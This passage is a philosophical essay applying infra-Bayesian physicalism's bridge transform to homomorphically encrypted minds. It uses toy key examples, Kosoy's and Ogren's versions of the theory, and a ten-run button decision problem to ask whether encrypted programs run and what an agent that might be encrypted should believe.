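The *bridge transform* derives which programs run from a joint belief. For a single program that outputs 0 or 1, the transform ranges over possible accounts of the world, each specifying the output, the physical state, and the set of outputs that state leaves open. The universe has run the program if the state leaves open only the actual output, and hasn't run it if the state leaves both open. An account can also spread its probability over several such combinations.

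The transform accepts an account if it passes this test:

1. Check that the actual output is always among the outputs left open.
2. Choose any rule for replacing outputs, such as "swap 0 and 1" or "make every output 1". Apply it to the account without touching the physical states.
3. Delete every part of the account where the new output is not among those left open.
4. Check that the agent's joint belief allows what remains. The account has to pass for every replacement rule.

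The remainder may have a total probability below 1, so IBP uses a slightly wider notion of belief that allows this. The idea behind the test is that if the physical world contains no trace of the output, we can change the output without changing the physical world and still have a situation the agent considers possible.

### One output bit and one key bit

Suppose the physical state is a single bit, and the agent believes that it equals the program's output. On one account, the output and the physical bit are both 0, and the program has not run. Swapping the output to 1 while the bit stays 0 contradicts the agent's belief, so the transform rejects this account. If we change the account so that the program *has* run, it passes. The physical state now allows only 0 as the output, so we delete the swapped output and have nothing left to check. Under the transform, the universe therefore runs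 the program.

Now suppose that the physical bit is the output XOR a uniformly random key bit that is not part of the physical state. Whatever the output is, the physical bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On one account, the output is 0, the physical bit is equally likely to be either, and the program has not run. After the swap, the output is 1 and the physical bit is still equally likely to be either, which is what the agent expects when the output is 1. The account passes, so the agent can't rule out that the program has not run.

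Finally, suppose the physical state also includes the key bit. The two physical bits are equal if the output is 0 and different if it is 1. Suppose the output is 0, both bits are 0, and the program has not run. Swapping would then give an output of 1 with equal bits, which is impossible. The same happens for every other combination, so the universe runs the program. The key is as random as before, and the agent still doesn't know it. The result is different only because the physical state now includes the key.

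In an intermediate case, the key bit is 0 three-quarters of the time and is not part of the physical state. An output of 0 then gives a physical bit of 0 with probability ¾, and an output of 1 does so with probability ¼. The two distributions overlap by ¼ at each value of the physical bit, or ½ in total. An account can assign "not run" a probability of at most ½, so the program runs with a probability of at least ½. As Kosoy tells Filan, the size of the overlap determines how likely the universe is to run the program.

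The transform never rejects an account just because the program has run in it, since the deletions remove everything that could fail the test. This is deliberate, because a closer look at the physical world might always reveal a trace of the program's output that a coarser description left out. So in the hidden-key case, the program may or may not run. Kosoy allows for this in the interview, saying that if the universe looks the same either way, it isn't running the program, "or at least you cannot be sure that it's running this program". The agent still has to plan as if the program did not run, because it plans for the worst case and the original theory requires that running more programs never makes an outcome worse.

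### Kosoy's argument about Alice

In the comments on Aaronson's post, Kosoy applied this test to Gottesman's Alice. The program's output is Alice's behaviour, so the test is whether the physical history would have been different had she behaved differently. Kosoy applies it using Alice's own model of the world, which combines what she knows about physics and mathematics. Alice can't predict how the encrypted states of the computer would vary with her behaviour, so in her model they are more or less random. Kosoy therefore thinks Alice should expect to experience nothing, except possibly if she knows the key or can break the encryption by brute force.

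This argument treats Alice's case like the one with the hidden key bit. Kosoy called it an informal sketch and thought it should be possible to prove the result rigorously. None of the next 150 comments addressed the argument.

### What the public key settles

The hidden key bit in the example works as a one-time pad, so the physical bit is compatible with either output. An FHE machine, by contrast, normally stores a public or evaluation key that determines the secret key.

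We can see the effect in the toy scheme whose secret key is 101. Suppose the machine stores public data that fit no other secret key, and its final ciphertext is 712, which encrypts a 1. On one account, the output is 1, the ciphertext is 712 and the program has not run. Swapping the output changes it to 0 but leaves the ciphertext at 712. Since 712 can't encrypt a 0 under the key 101, an agent with exact beliefs about the scheme rules out this combination, and the transform rejects the account. Without the public data, the secret key might have been 89, under which 712 does encrypt a 0.

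The same reasoning applies to every ciphertext in a scheme that always decrypts correctly, because no ciphertext in such a scheme can encrypt both 0 and 1 under the same key. So under the exact definition, the universe runs the encrypted program.

This result is compatible with the scheme's security, which limits only what efficient procedures can tell apart. The bridge transform depends on how much the two distributions overlap, and they don't overlap once the public key is part of the physical state.

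Kosoy's verdict therefore seems to require that Alice's beliefs be limited by what she can compute. The sketch suggests such a limit, since it refers to what Alice can predict and makes an exception for brute force. In a second comment, Kosoy suspected that agents inside black holes have no experiences either. Kosoy guessed that we should define the physical history by what someone could observe at the distant boundary of the universe. Nobody can feasibly infer the inside of a black hole from such observations, so programs inside it would count as not running. Kosoy added that a precise analysis would first have to express the physics in IBP.

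### Treating the key as an unknown output

The definitions allow for a limit of this kind. The secret key is itself the output of a program that searches for the key matching a given public key. An agent that can't carry out the search can leave the program's output open, just as it leaves Alice's behaviour open.

In a one-bit version, let *y* be Alice's output and *k* the output of the key search. The agent leaves both open and believes that the physical bit is *x* = *y* XOR *k*. If *x* is 0, then *y* and *k* are either both 0 or both 1. Consider the account on which both are 0 and the physical state leaves exactly these two possibilities open. This account passes. Replacing "both 0" with "both 1" still gives *x* = 0, so it is consistent with the agent's belief, and we delete any other replacement because it falls outside the two possibilities left open.

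On this account, the physical state determines that the two outputs are equal but not what either output is, so Alice's program does not count as having run. IBP allows for such partial results, where the physical world carries information about several programs jointly but not about each one separately.

This version also gives Kosoy's exceptions. If Alice learns that *k* is 0, the only remaining possibility is that both outputs are 0, and her program runs. If someone finishes the key search by brute force, the physical history contains *k*, and her program also runs.

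Kosoy doesn't spell any of this out in the comments, so it is only one way to complete the argument. It requires Alice to know that decryption always works but not what the key search would find, although both are mathematical facts. The bridge transform takes her beliefs as given, so a separate theory of limited reasoning has to explain which facts she may be uncertain about.

### Someone made the key

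Physical states in IBP are whole histories, which creates a harder problem. In Gottesman's story, somebody generated the keys, and presumably somebody still has the secret one. Alice knows this, though she doesn't know what the secret key is. She also knows how the key relates to the ciphertexts and to her own behaviour, because decrypting the machine's state with it gives a record of what she does.

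Her case then resembles the one in which the physical state includes the key bit, where the program runs even though the agent doesn't know the key. Limiting Alice's computing power doesn't change this, because anyone can quickly check whether a key, a ciphertext and a plaintext match. Kosoy's sketch considers only the computer's states, which look random on their own. The computer together with the disk holding the key does not look random in the same way, because if Alice behaved differently, the combination of ciphertext and key would be different.

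If this deduction from the definitions is right, Kosoy's exception is too narrow. Alice's program would run if anyone had ever made the key, whether or not she knew it. Drucker's brain emulation would also run, even though its key is in another galaxy. Destroying the key would make no difference, because it would still appear earlier in the history. The program might fail to run only if the encrypted state had arisen by chance, a possibility Taylor mentions, because the history would then contain no secret key.

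Alice could instead adopt a coarser hypothesis whose states include the computer but not the disk. IBP allows this, and on such a hypothesis her program may not run. But in the original theory, a more detailed description can add programs that definitely run but never removes any. The doubt about whether her program runs therefore just reflects what Alice has left out, and she has no good reason to leave out a disk she knows about.

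Kosoy could reply by restricting the physical history to what someone could feasibly infer from observations at the boundary, as in the comment about black holes. A key on a distant disk would probably still be part of the history, while a key burned long ago might not be. IBP would then disagree with Taylor, who argues that destroying the key does not change the encrypted mind. This reply would preserve Kosoy's verdict in some cases, but it would make the verdict depend on whether the key survives in readable form rather than on whether Alice knows it.

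Another question is how Alice should divide up her uncertainty, because her conclusion depends on it. In the one-bit example, she could replace the random key with two hypotheses. Under one, the physical bit always equals the output, and under the other it is always the opposite. The program runs under both. Because IBP applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately and then averages the results, Alice would be certain that the program runs. If she instead has one hypothesis that includes a coin toss, she can't be certain that it runs.

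A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't clearly favour the coin toss. With a 256-bit seed, there are 2²⁵⁶ hypotheses with a particular seed built in. Each is penalised by about 256 bits, so together they have roughly as much weight as one hypothesis with a random seed. An agent with unlimited computing power could consider them all and find the one that fits the public key, but Alice can't. Here too, the verdict depends on how the theory treats agents with limited computing power.

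### A more conservative transform

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025), with mathematics by Kosoy, revises the theory by removing the requirement that running more programs can never make things worse. That requirement had the strange consequences that the destruction of the universe would always be the worst possible outcome and that adding a separate world could never be bad, however miserable its inhabitants.

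The requirement came from how the original bridge transform works. The transform never rules out that a program runs, so an agent that plans for the worst case has to assume that every program it dislikes might be running. It would have to assume this whatever happened in the physical world, so such dislikes could never affect its choices.

Ogren's *conservative* bridge transform starts with the accounts that the original accepts, and keeps those in which the physical state leaves as much open as possible. (It then adds whatever follows from replacing outputs, to keep the result consistent.) Roughly speaking, a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must. Applying both definitions to the one-bit cases gives these results:

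| What the physical state contains | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| The output | The program runs | The program runs |
| The output XOR a fair key bit | It may or may not run | It does not run |
| The output XOR a key bit that is 0 three-quarters of the time | It runs with probability ½ or more | It runs with probability ½ |
| The output XOR a fair key bit, and the key bit itself | The program runs | The program runs |
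| The output XOR the unknown result of a key search | It may or may not run | It does not run, though the physical state settles the XOR |

The revision brings the theory closer to what Kosoy wrote about Alice in 2022. If her model contains only an encrypted state that looks random, the conservative transform gives a definite "does not run", where the original gave only "may not run". But the revision doesn't solve the problem with real FHE. When the physical state includes the secret key, or a public key that fixes it, exact beliefs rule out every account on which the program has not run. The conservative transform only selects from accounts the original allows, so it can't restore the ones that exact beliefs rule out.

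The conservative transform also makes disagreements sharper. Suppose the owner's hypothesis includes the key bit and Alice's leaves it out. With the original transform, the owner concludes that the program runs and Alice concludes that it may or may not, so learning about the key would only make her more certain. With the conservative transform, Alice concludes that it does not run, and learning about the key would reverse her view. Ogren acknowledges the related drawback that more informative beliefs can then lead to conclusions that less informative ones had excluded.

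### Should the answer depend on what the agent knows?

If we accept the limit on Alice's computing power and ignore the key's history, IBP resembles a criterion that limits how long it can take to find the readout map, where the searcher is the agent whose expectations are in question. The key's owner, using their own model, can conclude that the machine runs Alice, while Alice concludes that it doesn't.

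This is reasonable if the theory is only meant to guide an agent's choices. Alice has to use what she knows to decide whether to upload herself, and a fact she could never discover wouldn't help her. IBP also couldn't easily do without an agent's point of view, because the test becomes empty for someone who already knows every output. Kosoy has since renamed the theory *formal computational realism* and explained that, under it, a physical theory has no meaning until we combine it with beliefs about mathematics. If that is right, we shouldn't expect the physical facts alone to determine which programs a machine runs.

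But in Kosoy's sketch, Alice has no experiences because she doesn't know the key. This goes further than ordinary uncertainty, in which someone who doesn't know whether it is raining still thinks that it either is or isn't. Suppose Alice memorises the key the day before the upload and never thinks about it again. The encrypted emulation still reads the same emails and reacts to them in the same way, and the machine does the same kind of work on its ciphertexts. It is hard to believe that knowing a number she never uses determines whether she experiences anything.

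Decrypting the run later raises a similar difficulty. If the owner decrypts Alice's state on Friday and prints her opinion of the emails, her behaviour has a readable effect on the physical history, and the universe has run her program. The theory can accommodate this because it considers whole histories and doesn't assign a time to the running of a program. But if Alice's experience depends on whether her program is run, then what the owner does on Friday could determine whether she experienced anything on Monday. Alice would also have been wrong to expect nothing, since the decrypted Alice would remember reading the emails.

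In another comment on Aaronson's post, a reader called dubious suggested that an encrypted consciousness exists relative to its inhabitants but not relative to people who can never decrypt it. Kosoy's version of relativity gives priority to what Alice can work out before she goes in. A company that runs an encrypted spam filter can't use either version to decide whether its machine implements the filter unless it first says whose knowledge counts. That is a shortcoming in a theory of implementation. It is less of one in a theory of what Alice should expect, but such a theory still has to take account of everything Alice knows, including that somebody made the key.

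## What should an agent conclude if it may be running encrypted?

An agent that wonders whether it is running encrypted can't find out by examining itself. Suppose the same program runs twice on the same inputs, once unencrypted and once under FHE. As *Representation biases* (2025) points out, the decrypted states match those of the original computation step by step (or cycle by cycle, if the machine runs an encrypted interpreter). Everything the agent notices or concludes is part of those plaintext states. So if it concludes in the encrypted run that it is encrypted, it concludes the same thing in the unencrypted run, where it is wrong.

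The toy scheme with the key 101 would hide the encryption from the agent just as well as a secure scheme, even though anyone could break it. Even an agent with unlimited computing power would reach the same answer in both runs, so the result doesn't depend on any limit on what the agent can work out. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022), by contrast, argues that a simulated AI can't compute certain facts about how it is being simulated.

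The agent could get evidence from its inputs. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message and feed it to the hidden program, so an honest outsider could tell the agent that it is encrypted. But the agent can't reply to anyone who lacks the secret key. In the comments on Aaronson's 2022 post, a reader asked whether a mind inside the encryption could send a signal out, for instance through the timing of its computations. Aaronson answered that a scheme that allowed this would be insecure. An agent that gets sensible replies to its questions can infer that it is running unencrypted, that someone is decrypting its output, or that whoever replies is inside the encryption too. The last possibility is hard to exclude if the agent's surroundings might be simulated.

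When an agent would receive the same inputs whether or not it is running encrypted, it has to rely on a prior and on a criterion for which physical systems count as running it.

### Ten runs and a button

Suppose a company runs an agent's program once unencrypted and nine times encrypted, using a different key each time, and then erases the secret keys. The agent knows all this. In every run it can press a button, which causes it 1 unit of discomfort. In the unencrypted run, pressing also gives people outside a benefit worth 5 units. In the encrypted runs, pressing has no effect outside, because nobody can read the agent's choice.

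The program and its inputs are the same every time, so the agent presses in all ten runs or in none. A policy of pressing brings a total gain of 5, and a total loss of 10 if the encrypted runs count fully or 1 if they don't count.

These totals assume that the agent cares equally about every run that counts. More generally, let each encrypted run have weight *w*, compared with 1 for the clear run. Pressing then costs 1 + 9*w*, so it is worthwhile if *w* is less than 4/9. The agent's credence that it is encrypted is the encrypted runs' share of the total weight,

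9*w* / (1 + 9*w*),

which is 80% when *w* is 4/9. The agent should therefore press only if its credence is below 80%. (An agent that cared about its own discomfort but not about the other runs could press regardless. As long as it realised that all ten runs choose alike, it would expect to pay 1 and secure the 5.)

The simplest rule gives every run the same weight. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) applies it to someone whose brain state a computer will copy overnight. If the simulation belongs to the *reference class* (the set of observers the person might turn out to be), the person should wake up thinking the odds are 1:1 that they are the simulation. With nine encrypted copies, the odds are 9:1, so the agent should be 90% confident that it is one of them. Even this rule needs a way to count runs, since a machine that does every calculation three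 times to catch errors might contain one run or three.

Under infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) as Kosoy reads it, the universe doesn't run the encrypted programs, so *w* is 0 and the agent should press. If the physical history includes the moment when someone made the keys, the definitions seem to give the opposite verdict. But the two readings lead to different choices only if we change the example. An IBP agent cares about which computations the universe runs, so running the same program again on the same input adds nothing, and the loss from pressing would be 1 even if the encrypted runs counted. To make the runs count separately, we could show the agent a different random picture in each, without telling it which picture goes with the clear run.

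If the discomfort made a run worse than no run, the agent would need the revised theory in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*.

A third approach gives less weight to runs that take longer to describe. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) calls the equal count naive and proposes using algorithmic probability to work out how likely we are to be in a simulation. In the usual version, each extra bit of description halves the weight. If the readout map needs a 256-bit seed for the key, each encrypted run has a weight of 2⁻²⁵⁶, and the agent's credence that it is encrypted is about 8 × 10⁻⁷⁷. The security of the encryption hardly matters to the decision, since even a two-bit key would lower *w* to 1/4, which is low enough to make pressing worthwhile.

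If the machines keep their public keys, the description can include instructions for a key search instead of the keys. If we ignore the length of these instructions, *w* returns to 1 and the credence to 90%. But if they add 100 bits, the credence falls to about 7 × 10⁻³⁰. The number of bits depends on the programming language, and a language with a built-in command for this search might need hardly any. The choice of language usually matters less as evidence comes in, but here the agent gets no evidence that could correct for that choice.

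| How encrypted runs count | Weight of each | Credence of being encrypted | Cost of pressing | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 | 90% | 10 | No |
| IBP as Kosoy reads it | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Penalty for a 256-bit seed | 2⁻²⁵⁶ | About 8 × 10⁻⁷⁷ | Just over 1 | Yes |
| Key search, instructions ignored | 1 | 90% | 10 | No |
| Key search, 100 bits of instructions | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | About 7 × 10⁻³⁰ | Just over 1 | Yes |

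The agent may be unsure which row is right. If it assigns probability *q* to the view that encrypted runs count fully, and probability 1 − *q* to the view that they don't count at all, the expected loss from pressing is 1 + 9*q*. It should press only if *q* is less than 4/9.

One commenter on *ethics and anthropics of homomorphically encrypted*, a forum discussion about hidden civilisations, thinks we can only stipulate whether such observers belong in the reference class. That seems too pessimistic. The agent can't observe which criterion is right, but it can compare the arguments for each. For instance, it has reason to distrust a measure that gives a credence of almost nothing under one choice of programming language and 90% under another.

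### Knowing too much from the armchair

Taylor, writing as jessicata, extends her argument about digital computers to encrypted ones. If we knew that encrypted computations weren't conscious, we would know that we are not in an encrypted simulation, and that again seems too much to learn from the philosophy of mind. Taylor discusses a machine with its key nearby, but her argument works equally well if someone has erased the key.

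The inference itself is sound, and other philosophers accept similar ones. Godfrey-Smith (2023) discusses Chalmers's estimate of about a 25% chance that we live in a simulation. He notes that whether minds depend on what they are made of affects which kinds of simulation we might inhabit.

The conclusion is also not obviously too strong, because any criterion for implementation that excludes some systems lets an agent infer that it is not running on them. Someone who denies that rocks run brain emulations can infer that they are not running on a rock, which is no more presumptuous than inferring that they are not a thermostat. We could avoid all such inferences only by accepting every readout map, and then we would have to take seriously the possibility that we are running on a rock.

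The encrypted case is still more troubling than the rock, because the encrypted program goes through the same argument and also concludes that it is not encrypted. This doesn't refute the argument, but it means that all the support for the conclusion has to come from the premise that encrypted runs aren't conscious, and none from the fact that the agent reached that conclusion.

Lopez's view suggests another reply, because it treats the link between physics and experience as part of an agent's own prior. On this view, an agent that assumes it is unencrypted is giving more weight to the simpler hypotheses about where it is, without claiming to know an outside fact.

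Markus Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* similarly starts from what an agent should expect to observe next, rather than from what is the case, and applies this approach to puzzles including the simulation hypothesis. In the ten-run example, the agent observes the same things next in every run, so an agent that wanted only to predict its observations would not need to decide whether it was encrypted.

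Lopez's view answers the charge that the agent claims to know an outside fact, but it doesn't make the agent's extreme confidence any more reasonable. The agent knows that nine of the ten runs are encrypted, yet its credence that it is in one of them is only 8 × 10⁻⁷⁷. Someone who found it presumptuous for the agent to claim to know that it is unencrypted will probably find a prior this confident presumptuous too.

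The button also raises the question of whether pressing it would cause discomfort in nine other runs, which goes beyond the agent's own expectations. The agent has to use its prior to answer this too, as Lopez could say, but that is true of any factual question, and we don't usually conclude that the answer is only a matter of the agent's prior.

### A belief that all ten runs share

Suppose the agent accepts Kosoy's verdict and concludes that it is in the unencrypted run. All ten runs produce this conclusion. If the nine encrypted runs count as running the agent, the agent is mistaken in those nine. If they don't, nobody in them holds the belief, so it is correct whenever anyone holds it.

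An agent that assigns 90% to being encrypted is just as consistent, since by its own standard nine of the ten agents that hold this credence are encrypted. The agreement among the runs therefore doesn't favour either view. Bets don't help either, because their outcome depends on whether encrypted runs count. If an agent bets 1 unit at even odds that it is in the clear, it wins once and loses nine times, which leaves it 8 units behind if encrypted runs count and 1 unit ahead if they don't.

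The belief is less secure if it rests on introspection. The agent might infer that it is in the clear because it is obviously having experiences and encrypted runs have none, but the encrypted runs produce the same report of having experiences. Some philosophers would say that a conscious being has evidence that its unconscious duplicate lacks, but this evidence can't change what the program concludes or does, because the program does the same thing in both cases. To hold the belief stably, the agent has to base it on a criterion of implementation.

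The test is harder when the inputs eventually differ between runs. Suppose the company announces that a bell will ring at noon, but only in the clear run. An agent certain that it is running in the clear will be certain that it will hear the bell. In the nine encrypted runs, noon passes in silence. The program must then either decide that encrypted runs count after all, in which case its earlier belief was not stable, or keep the belief and conclude that nobody, itself included, is experiencing the silence.

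IBP agents can avoid this difficulty because they don't start by assuming that they exist. Ogren describes them as using functional decision theory, which roughly means that an agent chooses what its program will output wherever the program runs. The agent mainly considers hypotheses in which its program has some influence. It can decide in advance what to do after silence without asking which run it is. If Kosoy is right, the universe never runs the program on that input, so the plan for silence makes no difference.

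For the same reason, the agent can be cautious in the silent runs. Avoiding discomfort there helps if those runs count and loses nothing if they don't. When the agent can wait until noon, it should plan to press if the bell rings and not otherwise. This plan loses 1 and yields 5 in every row of the table, so the agent doesn't need to settle which criterion is correct.

### The encrypted workers

Taylor's imaginary firm, which runs its emulated workers encrypted and keeps the key on hand, hopes to get the work without anyone experiencing it.

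An encrypted run passes the counterfactual test and meets a limit on the time it takes to apply the readout map, so encryption doesn't help the firm under either criterion. If implementing the program is enough for experience, someone experiences the work, and the firm has only made the program much more expensive to run.

If we instead limit the time it takes to find the map, the machine is still running the worker as far as the firm is concerned, because the firm can get the key just by opening a file. Erasing the key would change this, but then the firm could no longer read the work.

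Penalizing key length leads to stranger results. If the map has to contain the key, the firm could make the worker's discomfort count for as little as it liked by choosing a longer key. If the map can read the key from the firm's disk, it only has to include the disk's location, which may take far fewer than 256 bits. Distant locations generally take more bits to specify, so the worker's discomfort would count for more with the key in the next room than with the key abroad. Letting the map search for the key would limit both effects if the machine stored its public key. But these results suggest that description length is a poor measure of how much discomfort matters, whatever its merits as a guide to what an agent should expect.

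Under IBP, how much of the worker's computation the universe runs depends on how much the firm decrypts. If the firm publishes the worker's reports, different reports would have changed the physical history, so the universe runs at least the computation that produces them. If the firm decrypts only a yes-or-no answer at the end of the day, then on Kosoy's reading the universe might not run the worker's whole afternoon, because many different afternoons could have led to the same answer. But if the physical history includes the disk that holds the key, the universe runs the whole afternoon, just as it runs Alice's program.

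The workers' memories would also be a problem for the firm. A worker decrypted in the evening remembers the day and may say that it was tedious. Anyone who thinks encryption prevents experience has to treat this as a memory of something nobody experienced. But the worker is now running unencrypted, so any tiredness or resentment is as real as it would be after an unencrypted day. The firm could remove the memories by restoring the worker from a backup every morning, but that would work just as well without encryption.

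The firm's secrecy may make outsiders suspicious. A commenter on *ethics and anthropics of homomorphically encrypted* argues that a civilisation that hides inside encryption and withholds its keys gives others reason to suspect it, because if they would approve of how it lives, it could allow limited access or prove what is going on inside. The post's author objects that the inhabitants may not have chosen to be encrypted. The firm's workers may not have chosen it either, so a suspicious inspector has a reason to demand the key, but not to switch off the machine.
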